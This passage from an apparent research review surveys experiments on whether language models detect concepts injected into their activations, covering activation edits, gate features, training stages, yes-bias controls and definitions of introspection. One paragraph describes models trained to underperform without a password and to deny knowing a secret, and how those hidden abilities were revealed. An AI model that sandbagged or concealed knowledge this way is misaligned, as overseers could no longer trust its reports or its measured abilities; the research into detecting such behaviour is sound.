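The Qwen experiments changed only the prompt, but Macar, Yang and colleagues changed the model itself in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They worked mainly with Google's open model Gemma3-27B, which reports about 38% of injected concepts at its best settings. Two small changes to its activations made it report many more, with few or no extra false alarms, so they call the ability "substantially underelicited". They also traced the path from injection to report and found that part of it seems to be missing before post-training, which complicates the idea that the ability was there all along.

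### Five hundred concepts and four rates

The test and its prompt follow Lindsey's. The team used his 50 concepts and 450 more, usually running 100 injected trials for each. By default, they added the vector at layer 37 of 62 with a strength of 4. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the replies and counted gibberish as a failure to detect.

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of injected trials in which the model reports an injection |
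| False positives | Share of untouched trials in which it reports one |
| Detection with naming | Share of injected trials in which it reports an injection and names the concept |
| Forced identification | Share of injected trials in which it names the concept after the researchers begin its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" |

The detection rate averaged 38.2% but varied widely between concepts. Gemma reported 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never reported 63 others. It reported "garlic" every time but never "silk" or "mirrors". In one "mirrors" trial, it denied any injection and then wrote about the limits of self-perception.

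The false positive rate was 0%, but this depended on the trial numbers and the wording of the prompt. The prompt includes a trial number, and the team used only 1 to 10 because some other numbers caused false reports. For example, "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma falsely report a thought about apples. Two of the seven prompt wordings also raised false positives and lowered detection. One of these asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections.

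### Two changes to the model

When an assistant model declines a harmful request, its activations shift along a characteristic direction. Macar and colleagues suspected that the training behind these refusals also teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed this direction from Gemma's activations. At an injection strength of 2, Gemma then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, and both detected and named 24.1%, up from 4.6%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

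The team used the lower strength because the altered model became incoherent at higher ones. This makes the baseline lower than the 38% of injections that the ordinary model detects at strength 4. Removing the direction also helped in four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, though the average benefit at strength 2 was negligible in OLMo-3.1-32B. Removing a random direction mostly didn't help.

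A general urge to say "yes" would have raised false positives about as much as detection. A lower threshold for reporting could explain the whole gain, though. If the margins on both kinds of trial follow bell curves with the same spread, as assumed for the logic task, the sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p below it. For the altered model this gives 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.81. Now keep d′ at 1.81 and move the threshold until only 0.1% of untouched trials produce a "yes". The model would then detect 10% of injections, very close to the 10.8% it started with. (It takes about 3,000 untouched trials without a false positive to rule out a true rate of 0.1%.)

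The calculation is rough, but it supports the claim that the original model was underelicited. If only the threshold moved, the original could already tell the trials apart as well as the altered model can. The share of detections with the right name also stayed about the same, at 43% before the alteration and 38% after.

The other change was a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations at one layer on every trial. The researchers trained it on 8,000 trials covering 400 concepts, with a concept injected in half of the trials. The target reply was "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word" followed by the concept when there was an injection, and a plain denial when there wasn't. They tested the vector on 100 new concepts. The best vector, at layer 29, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, detection with naming by 54.7 and forced identification by 21.9. There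 were still no false positives.

Since detection can't exceed 100%, the unmodified model must have detected at most about 25% of injections in this comparison, well below its 38% average in the main test. The vector's advantage over the unmodified model at its best settings is therefore probably smaller than 75 points.

The vector also made the model worse at some other kinds of self-report. In one test, the conversation included a reply that someone else had written in the model's name. The ordinary model disowned such replies 36.3% of the time, and the altered one 16.1%. The altered model also disowned its own replies less often (3.1% instead of 5.6%), so it had become more inclined to claim any reply as its own. But d′, which measures how well the model told the two kinds of reply apart, also fell, from about 1.24 to 0.88. In another test, the researchers added hints to exam questions.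 Among cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model's reasoning mentioned the hint fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on MMLU, and from 44.6% to 19.4% on GPQA, a set of harder science questions.

Macar and colleagues attribute this to the short, confident replies in the training data, since the altered model's answers were about half as long. The vector elicits reports of injected concepts without making the model better at describing itself in general.

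### From injection to report

At least part of the computation behind the reports responds to a disturbance in either direction, so concept vectors that happen to point towards "yes" don't fully explain them. If a single direction determined whether the model gave a report, adding the difference between two concept vectors and subtracting it could not both cause one. Both did so 23.3% of the time for pairs of easily detected concepts, and 3.2% of the time for pairs of poorly detected ones.

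To find it, the team used transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate one part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. A transcoder breaks the MLP's work into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. The proposed mechanism runs as follows:

1. The injection changes the activations at layer 37.
2. In the layers just after it, large numbers of "evidence carrier" features respond, more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Some belong to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is "granite". Others respond to interjections and similar turns of phrase.
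3. These features suppress "gate" features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, which push the answer towards "no". The most important gate normally responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no". It is most active when there is no injection.
4. With the gates suppressed, the default "no" weakens and the model can report the injection.

To test each step, the researchers set features in an injected trial back to their values without an injection. They called this ablation. Ablating a gate switches the "no" back on. They also did the reverse, copying values from an injected trial into an untouched one.

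| Features | Reports of an injection when set back in injected trials | Reports of an injection when copied into untouched trials |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | About 10.5% |

In tests of the link between evidence carriers and gates on six concepts, setting all the carriers back roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Setting back only the top 5% of carriers also had a substantial effect.

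The gate result is partly expected, because the researchers chose the features that push hardest towards "no". But choosing features this way doesn't guarantee an effect on the answer. When they did the same with the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes", detection hardly changed. So a report seems to depend more on removing a "no" than on adding a "yes".

The gates explain only part of the reporting, since copying their values into untouched trials produced reports less often than a real injection does. They also matter less for naming the concept. Setting them back lowered forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so a model can deny an injection and still identify the concept. A similar default "no" might explain the late drop in "yes" in Qwen-32B, but nobody has looked for these gates there.

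Transcoders only approximate the layers they imitate, so their features may not match the model's own computation. Zou, Sun and colleagues make this criticism in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026) and avoid the problem by intervening on attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens. Their prompt lists ten labelled tokens. They inject a concept at one of these tokens or at none, and the model has to answer with a label or "none". They read the answer from the logits for the first token of the reply, so they don't need another model to judge it.

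Averaged over six kinds of label, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B named the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. The injected concepts were ones that had worked well in earlier trials. On trials without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time. In each model, the researchers found 32 attention heads in the middle layers that affect whether it reports a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer that affect which position it reports. Setting the middle-layer heads back to their uninjected values suppressed reports even when the later heads still encoded the location.

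Like Macar and colleagues, Zou and colleagues found that separate parts of a model control whether it reports something and what it reports. Their results differ on attention, because Macar and colleagues found no individual head that mattered in Gemma3-27B. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model that has to say where an injection happened needs attention to carry that information to the end of the prompt. Zou and colleagues also searched for groups of heads that work together, which a test of one head at a time can miss.

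### The stage at which the ability appears

The base version of Gemma3-27B can't tell injected trials from untouched ones. It answered that it detected an injection in 42.3% of untouched trials and in 39.5–41.7% of injected ones, except at the highest strength. Because the model often gave both answers, a real difference would have shown up in them, so a badly placed threshold like the one in the logic task can't explain this failure.

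OLMo-3.1-32B is useful for finding out when the ability appears, because its developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred (w) and one rejected (l). It minimises

−log σ(β [log p(w)/p₀(w) − log p(l)/p₀(l)])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under a frozen copy, β a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one more than the frozen copy does.

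The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version both had high false positive rates, and neither could distinguish the two kinds of trial. DPO reduced false positives to about 0%, with a moderate detection rate. To see which part of DPO matters, Macar and colleagues trained the supervised version on 5,000 pairs from OLMo's public data, changing one thing at a time.

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection minus false positives (points) |
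|---|---|
| Supervised, as published | −11.5 |
| After DPO, as published | +9.8 |
| Supervised, then the team's own DPO | +14.4 |
| The same, with preferred and rejected assigned at random | +0.6 |
| The same, with preferred and rejected swapped | −21.8 |
| Supervised, then imitation of the preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| DPO on the base model, without the supervised stage | +8.4 |

The effect seems to depend on the contrast between better and worse replies, because imitating the better ones did not produce it. The subject of the pairs mattered less. Training on multilingual examples alone gave +14.9, and leaving out any one subject still gave at least +8.3. The data came from ordinary assistant training, so the ability appears to be a by-product. The strength of the training also mattered, since a larger β removed the effect. On Gemma's base model, the team's DPO reached +4.6 at best,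 compared with +38.2 for Google's finished version.

In the supervised model, an injection made a report less likely, by 11.5 points. This may be a reversed ranking, as in the logic task with arbitrary letters, in which case DPO would partly correct the direction of an existing response. Incoherence could also produce the drop without any such response, because strong injections cause incoherence and the judge counts incoherent replies as failures to detect. The yes-minus-no margins, measured before the model writes anything, would help distinguish these explanations.

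### What "latent" means here

"Latent" is a reasonable word for the finished Gemma model, because the path from injection to report exists and a small change makes the model use it more often. The main gate in this model is most active without an injection and becomes less active when the team adds or subtracts a concept vector. The base model shows this pattern only weakly. The researchers had used transcoders trained on the finished model, which might fit the base model badly, but a test without transcoders gave a similar result. In the finished model, replacing the output of layer 45's MLP with its average from trials without an injection lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. No single layer had a meaningful effect in the base model.

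So post-training appears to build at least the gates. Some of the evidence carriers probably form during pretraining, because a feature for geological terms helps predict text whether or not anyone injects "granite". If so, post-training connects these existing features to an answer, and the base model has only some of the parts the ability needs. If we called the ability latent in the base model, the word would apply to anything a model could learn from what it already represents.

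Post-training seems to both enable and discourage accurate reports, so the refusal result doesn't show that a model with less post-training would report more.

### Revealing an ability or installing it

The bias vector is the same on injected and untouched trials, so any difference between them must come from the injection and the model's own weights. Macar and colleagues argue that the vector mainly amplifies parts the model already had. The vector helps even when the injection comes after the layer where they add it, and the layers where injections work best stay roughly the same.

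The paper's appendices complicate this. The vector suppresses the most important gate and increases the contribution of features in the last few layers, which otherwise play little part. From about layer 33, the logit lens also shows a general "yes" in the vector. The model seems to keep using its existing evidence but to get past the default "no" in a new way. This still fits underelicitation better than it fits a new skill, although a constant vector could in principle switch on a computation that the model never normally performs. Training the same kind of vector for the base model, which lacks the ability, would be a good control.

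Retraining more of the model raises scores but gives weaker evidence of underelicitation. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections, using a small set of additional weights called an adapter, and tested them on 121 new concepts. Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named 71.2% correctly. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. No model gave a false positive on trials without an injection.

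Several details suggest that this training taught the models something new. The detector learned to recognise a particular kind of vector. When the researchers built concept vectors by other methods, Gemma 2 9B detected 64–96% of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, and at most 9% of those that didn't. It also paid a high price. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on a set of school maths problems. (Using the adapter at 90% strength kept detection intact and restored some of the loss.)

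Rivera and Africa nevertheless argue that training redirected a computation that was already there. In the trained Gemma model, different concept vectors start out pointing in different directions and gradually turn towards a shared one by the last layer. A simple formula, Av + b, can predict this change, where v is the concept vector and A and b are fitted to 140 concepts. For 28 new concepts, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real changes (1 would mean exactly the same direction). Adding the predicted change directly at the last layer made a report about as likely as a full injection did, with a probability of 0.503 against 0.502.

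A formula of the same kind works almost as well for the untrained model, with a similarity of 0.79 against 0.83 for a comparable fit to the trained one. But the change it predicts for the untrained model doesn't cause a report in the trained one. The formula's fit is therefore weak evidence that the ability existed before training. Later layers in any network transform an added vector, and a simple formula may predict the result even if no part of the model treats it as a sign of interference. Training seems to have linked that result to the word "yes".

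In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain go further and write that training "unlocks" an ability. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B was right 9.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and its best combination of layer and strength reached only 15.4%. After at most three rounds of training on about 1,000 examples each, it was right 60.6% of the time. The larger Llama models improved less, the 3B from 14.4% to 34.7% and the 8B from 16.8% to 28.3%, but both had already scored 100% at their best settings before training.

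The main argument for "unlocking" is that the trained 1B model also improved at a task it hadn't practised, picking the sentence with the stronger of two injections. Its average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. At some settings it scored 100%, compared with a best score of 49.9% before training, so some benefit of training did carry over. But to average only 52.2%, it must have done worse than guessing at other settings.

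For the 1B model, "install" is the better word, at least for the task it practised. Its untrained answers gave no sign that it could find the injection, and a few thousand examples were enough to teach it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues more generally that fine-tuning may solve such a task by creating a mechanism specific to it. Gemma3-27B is a stronger case for underelicitation because the change to it was small and it already reported many injections beforehand.

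### Models with a known hidden ability

In all of these studies, there is no independent way to know what the model could do beforehand. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability or a secret in a model themselves. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Using the password showed that the ability was still there. Further training on a few good examples, without the password, often restored it and sometimes restored other locked abilities. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Writing the first words of the model's reply, a method similar to the forced identification test, was among the most effective ways to reveal the secret.

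A hidden ability of this kind can return after very little training, and training on one task may also restore performance on others. The bias vector only partly fits this pattern. It worked on new concepts but not on other kinds of self-report, and it took 8,000 trials to train. The comparison is limited because a lock that researchers add with a little training may be easier to undo than a habit formed throughout post-training.

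*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to separate a model's skill at reporting from the information it reports. Researchers make many copies of a model and train each to behave differently, such as by agreeing more often with the user's opinions. They then train one adapter that makes these copies answer questions about how their behaviour changed, and attach it to a new copy that was not used to train it. The adapter may well give the new copy the skill of answering, but it contains no record of how that copy was changed. If the answer is specific and correct, and the behaviour is unlike those in the training set, the information must come from the copy's own weights.

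The same logic could test the claim about Gemma. Researchers could train the model to deny every injection, then apply the bias vector or remove the refusal direction. Before this training, Gemma always reports injections of "garlic" and never those of "silk". If the intervention restored the original pattern across the 500 concepts, it would be revealing an ability the researchers knew was there. If it made all the concepts about equally easy to detect, it would more likely be installing a new one.

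## Whether the reports concern the model's internal state

The evidence that open models such as Qwen-32B and Gemma3-27B detect injected concepts consists mostly of "yes" answers. An injection disturbs the calculation that produces the answer, so it could make "yes" more likely even if the model detects nothing. In that case, better elicitation would produce more "yes" answers without revealing an ability to detect injected concepts.

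### A push towards "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this possibility in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept into one sentence of the prompt, asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there, and measured the yes-minus-no margin. Without an injection, the margin was −3.96. A strong injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, which increased the probability of "yes" from about 2% to about 32%. Relative to the no-injection baseline, detection appeared to be 97.3% accurate.

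They then repeated the injections with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The margin on these questions rose by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on these questions and on the question about injections had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average, so the shift was not specific to the question about injections.

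The results are less consistent in other models. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, makes the same comparison in 14 open models from five families. On average, the margin on the injection question moved by only 0.013 more than the margins on the control questions, a difference well within chance. But the difference varied by model. It was +4.14 in Qwen 1.7B and +3.27 in Llama 3B, but −2.79 in OLMo 7B and −2.83 in Qwen 32B.

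The post's explanation is that injections make models less certain, so that all margins shrink towards zero. Suppose an injection multiplies every margin m by the same factor c, between 0 and 1. The margin then changes by

cm − m = −(1 − c) m

Margins move toward zero, and those furthest from zero move most. With c = 0.6, a margin of −4 on the injection question would rise by 1.6, and a margin of −9 on "Is the Earth flat?" would rise by 3.6. A model that detects nothing can therefore show a positive or a negative difference, depending on where its margins start. A fair comparison needs control questions that start at the same margin as the injection question.

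As a test of this account, the post also reports results for questions whose answer is obviously "yes", such as whether the Earth is round. In several models the injections pushed these answers towards "no", which a constant push towards "yes" can't explain. In some others the answers moved towards "yes", and the pattern is clear only in a plot of the shifts against the starting margins.

Shrinking margins don't fully explain the Qwen-32B results. With the document on introspection, an injection raised the log odds of "yes" from −4.8 to −0.4. In vgel's version, questions with an obvious "no" went only from about −11.5 to −9.9, although they had further to move. No single factor fits both. (The pizza question can't test this account, because a margin that starts near zero has no room to shrink.)

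Lederman and Mahowald tested for a narrower bias, towards answering "yes" to any question that resembles the test. During injections into Qwen3-235B, they asked whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At layer 30 and the highest injection strength, the model said yes to the first question 29% of the time and to the second 16.3%. At the layers where they trust its reports, it claimed an injection into itself more often than it said yes to any of these questions. Bias probably explains some of its detections there, but not all.

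### Asking where instead of whether

Hahami and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could locate an injected concept, because a general bias towards answering "yes" would not help it pick the right sentence. They showed the model ten short, numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one it was. They began the reply themselves, so that the next token had to be a number, and read the answer from the logits. They altered each sentence in a list in turn, so a preference for certain positions could not raise the average score.

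The model named the right sentence 88% of the time when the injection was at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing. It did no better than guessing when the injection was at layer 11 or later. In another test, two sentences received injections of different strengths, and the model picked the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. So the model could report something about the injections, even though its "yes" answers had not shown this.

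After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. The answer took more layers to form. In a version with five sentences, the logit lens gave the right number in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. A late injection probably fails because too few layers remain and because the network gradually dampens the disturbance.

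This design removes the bias towards "yes" but may leave a related one. If the model attends more to the altered sentence, it may become more likely to answer any question about the list with that sentence's number. Asking the model which sentence is the most cheerful while the injection is active would test this. If it chose the altered sentence just as often, the 88% result would be weak evidence that the model detects injections.

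### Probes and answers during training

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran a nine-sentence version of this test on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies of the model from throughout its training. To the activations at every word of one sentence, they added the vector

α r v

Here v has length 1, r is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, and α is the strength. At α = 4, the setting for the results below, the injected vector is four times as long as a typical activation at that layer. Half of the vectors stood for concepts and half were random.

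The model's answer was the digit from 1 to 9 to which it assigned the highest probability. The probe read the layer 24 activations at the same final token. The probe was trained on 288 labelled trials at a time, whereas the model was given no examples. Random guessing would give 11.1% accuracy.

| State of OLMo 3 32B | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 37.2% | – |
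| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The untrained network is the best argument against reading too much into a probe. Its weights are random, yet the probe located the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Attention carries a trace of the disturbance to later tokens even when the network has learned nothing, so a probe can read the location from a network that has no ability to use it. In a separate test without any question, the trace was still faintly readable 256 tokens after the list (19.1%, compared with 10.9% without an injection). Blocking attention to the altered sentence removed the trace completely.

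After 8.4 billion tokens, the model had completed only about 0.15% of its first stage of pretraining and may not have been able to follow the question. The gap between 98.3% and 11.1% may therefore not be evidence of hidden knowledge. Training had made the location much easier to read, perhaps as a by-product of learning to carry information forward through a text. Showing underelicitation would require finding a prompt that gets the answer from this early model.

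The released base model answers correctly 89.6% of the time, so its computation can use the information, and it is fair to say that the model has it. This success is less impressive because a simple classifier also finds the location almost perfectly. The result also shows that this kind of report doesn't need post-training. The base version of Gemma3-27B couldn't tell injected trials from untouched ones, but it had to judge whether an injection had happened, while OLMo only had to say where.

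The model's accuracy was 89.6% with the injection at layer 0 but 37.7% with it at layer 6. A tester who tried only layer 6 would have badly underrated the model's ability to locate injections. But moving the injection changes what there is to detect, so the layer 0 result doesn't show that the model could have done better at layer 6. The probe's 83.1% is a reason to suspect that it could. Testing this would require keeping the injection at layer 6 and changing the question, adding examples, or correcting any preference for certain digits. Rubin and colleagues scored the raw answers, so such a preference could account for part of the gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's.

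Layer 0 is also a rather early place to intervene. Adding a vector four times as long as the activations there largely obscures the words, so the later layers receive something close to a garbled sentence. A model that reports the disturbance may be doing something closer to detecting an error in its input than to examining its internal state.

Vector size may also explain a conflict with Zou and colleagues, who found that models located random vectors less often than chance, even though these were as long as the concept vectors. They altered a single token and let the model answer "none". When a large vector was added to a whole sentence at layer 6 of OLMo, the model located random vectors 32.6% of the time and concept vectors 42.8% of the time, so what the vector represents seems to matter less at that strength.

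### Answers that hardly ever change

Ferrara found that a probe could detect changes in eight smaller models, but the models' answers gave no sign of them. To rule out the possibility that the test was too insensitive, Ferrara trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on 400 kinds of intervention and tested it on 100 new ones and 100 unaltered trials. The adapted model got all 200 right, so the test can register accurate reports when a model gives them.

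Ferrara also asked how large an effect the data could have missed. According to this equivalence test, the AUC of the models' reports is less than 0.15 percentage points above guessing. For yes-or-no answers,

AUC = ½ + ½ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

so the measured AUC of 0.5007 means that the two rates differed by about 0.14 percentage points.

That limit is remarkably tight for 11,216 pairs of trials. If the reports were plain yes-or-no answers, the altered and unaltered trials in a pair must almost always have got the same answer, by a rough calculation at least 99% of the time. A model can keep giving the same answer even when the alteration changes how strongly it favours that answer, so the limit applies only to what the models wrote. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence did separate the trials to some extent, which suggests that there was a difference to detect.

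Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the model's internal state and its report. A threshold offset can cause such a failure, as it did when Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to every logic problem. The yes-minus-no margins would show whether an offset also caused the failure here.

### Two conditions for introspection

Suppose a model does report injections accurately and without a bias. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel argue that this still falls short of introspection in the strong sense, a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own internal states. They set two conditions:

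- **Privileged access.** The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone.
- **Second-order computation.** The report must come from a representation about another of the model's representations, such as "my normal processing was disturbed".

They use the first condition to re-examine an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had a model read short descriptions of actions. The team sorted the descriptions into two groups by where the model's activations fell along some direction. They then showed the model some descriptions with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Llama models did this well, which looked like knowledge of their own activations.

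But the activations depend on the text, so the labels may follow some property of the text that the model can learn from the examples. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The classifier matched or beat the models on the direction in which the activations varied most. They also tested a direction that a probe had learned from ethical labels, this time by shuffling the labels before training the probe. The new direction still defined clear groups, but the groups no longer matched anything obvious in the text, and the models' accuracy fell to roughly that of always choosing the larger group.

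A second case concerns prompts that contradict what a model has learned, for instance by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly the true and false answers were each present in the model's activations, sorted the results into three levels, and had the model predict the level for each answer. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false one. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%. With Llama 3 70B, the classifier was ahead by a few points at most.

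These classifiers show that a model could do the tasks without examining its internal state, but not that it did. Singh and colleagues claim only that it could, which is enough to undermine the original evidence.

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since the text is the same with and without the injection. The second condition is much harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, but like a thermostat, it would not be a self-monitor.

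Ferrara draws a similar line between first-order leakage, where the disturbance itself pushes the report towards certain words, and second-order access, where another part of the computation reads the disturbed state. The proposed test is to weaken the injection until the model's next-token predictions hardly change:

m₀ = limit, as D approaches 0, of [P("yes" | injection, D) − P("yes" | no injection)]

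Here D measures how much the injection changes those predictions. If m₀ is above zero, the model reports injections too weak to damage its output, so it can't be inferring them from the damage. Ferrara's models reported nothing at any strength, so it is not yet known how well the test works.

### Prompts that pass for injections

In Lindsey's experiment with Claude, some trials injected a concept into the model's activations and others left them untouched. This design can't distinguish a model that detects injections from one that detects anything unusual, because both would give the same answers. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, which left the activations alone but began the prompt with a long series of statements that the model was obsessed with some concept and had to bring it into every reply.

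The table shows how often the models classified each kind of trial as an injection. When given three options, they could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt.

| Model | Options | Untouched | Injected | Unusual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Two | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three | 17.2% | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (second wording) | Three | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% |

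When Gemma had to choose between "an injected thought" and "nothing happened", it reported an injection in response to the unusual prompt more than four times as often as it correctly reported a real one. This counts against the claim that its reports track interventions on its activations, but the question was also slightly unfair, because neither answer was correct when the prompt had told the model to think of nothing but olives.

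The third option rules out that explanation, and Llama 3.1 8B still couldn't tell injections from unusual prompts. Singh and colleagues say the same of the 70B model. With the main wording, it chose "injection" too often in all types of trial. Its results with the second wording look like weak discrimination rather than none, because it reported an injection in 40.2% of injected trials but only 17.3% of trials with an unusual prompt. In injected trials, though, it chose prompt manipulation almost as often as injection, at 37.6%.

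Singh and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect scores wouldn't satisfy the second condition. A model could learn to recognise the signature of an injected vector without representing its own states. It could also monitor its states without identifying the source of a disturbance, much as a person can feel dizzy without knowing whether the cause is illness or a boat's motion. The test helps show whether the reports are about injections in particular.

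### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald accept that models detect injections but argue that the detection is content-agnostic. On this view, a model detects that something is wrong and then guesses the concept. Its guesses are sometimes correct because the injected vector makes the right word more likely.

In 4,733 trials, Qwen3-235B correctly reported an injection but named the wrong concept, and in 74.8% of these it said "apple". Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. "Apple" seems to be a default for Qwen, which gives the word a 97% probability when simply asked to name a word. The wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. These results show a tendency to guess default words, but they don't directly measure whether the wrong guesses were related in meaning to the injected concepts.

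In three further experiments, Lederman and Mahowald tried to separate detection from naming:

- They replaced the model's early "Ok." with the injected word, such as "Bread." This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 and 11.4 percentage points. False positives stayed at zero, so the odd word alone didn't prompt a report.
- They stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Detection barely changed, but at layers 50 to 90 Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
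- They counted the words before Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct ones came after about 15 with an injection at layer 20, and after about 43 at layer 35, as if the vector needed time to overcome the default.

The second experiment is weaker than it looks. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald chose layers within this range for the word-count experiment because Qwen distinguished injections into itself from injections into another model at those layers. So Qwen separated the two kinds of injection most clearly at layers where its reports of detection are least trustworthy.

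*Introspection or entropy?* describes a more direct test, in which one concept, such as "masquerades", is injected while the model is asked whether it detects a thought about another, such as "oceans". A model that could identify the injected concept should be more likely to answer "yes" when asked about that concept than about a different one. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference, even though each mismatched pair was chosen to be as dissimilar as possible. But the injection remained active while the models read the question and answered, and some of them may not have been detecting injections at all.

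Lederman and Mahowald don't treat any of this as evidence against introspection. They compare it to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential 1977 account of human introspection, in which people often invent plausible explanations for their own mental processes. On their reading, a model does detect that something is unusual, but makes up the rest.

### What the replies establish

One response is to define introspection less strictly. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) adopts a lightweight definition that doesn't require direct, immediate knowledge of one's own states and gives privileged access a smaller role. This has precedents in philosophy and psychology, where some accounts hold that people learn about their own minds partly by inference. Zou and colleagues similarly count detecting an internal anomaly as introspective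 access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise use functional definitions of this kind, but object that the phrase "introspective awareness" suggests something stronger. Much of this disagreement would disappear if everyone said which definition they meant. A study that meets a functional definition still has to deal with the bias towards "yes", because a report that only reflects that bias isn't accurate under any definition.

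Another reply is that a model can sometimes identify which concept was injected. One of the researchers behind the Qwen-32B experiments objected, in the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*, that the injections there stayed active during the answer, which adds noise and lets the vector supply the right word directly. The Qwen-32B team removed the vector before asking, so neither uncertainty nor a push towards "yes" can explain why Qwen partly succeeded at picking the concept from a shuffled list. The team accepts, though, that this doesn't show that the model recognised the concept as injected.

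The evidence from mechanisms is stronger against some objections than others. If an injection simply pushed the answer towards certain words, there would be no reason to expect separate components for whether a model reports something and what it reports. Zou and colleagues tested their two groups of attention heads by giving one group the values from an injection at one position and the other group the values from an injection at a second position. The models named the second position in 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

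They also asked why models locate some concepts better than others. The disturbances in the attention keys were only slightly larger for the well-located concepts, by a factor of 1.08 to 1.22. The alignment between the heads' queries and the disturbance differed more, by a factor of 1.20 to 1.80. A simple detector of large activations, like the rule Singh and colleagues imagine, would depend only on size.

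None of this shows second-order computation. In Gemma3-27B, the most important gate between injection and report normally responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no", which is routine for a language model. Hahami and colleagues likewise think their model locates injections with the same general-purpose attention it uses for ordinary text. If that is the whole mechanism, Singh and colleagues would see no reason to call it introspection. They would be more impressed by a feature that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model uses, for instance, to hedge its answers.

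The best-controlled positive result, in their view, involves no injections. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between items such as flats or holidays on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with randomly chosen priorities. The training data included the choices but not the priorities. When asked how much each feature mattered, the model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the priorities that guided its choices. The original GPT-4o's guesses correlated at only 0.10, so common sense can't explain the result. But the training may have stored a fact about each set of priorities, which the model could later recall without observing its decisions as it made them.

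### Disputes about size and disputes about kind

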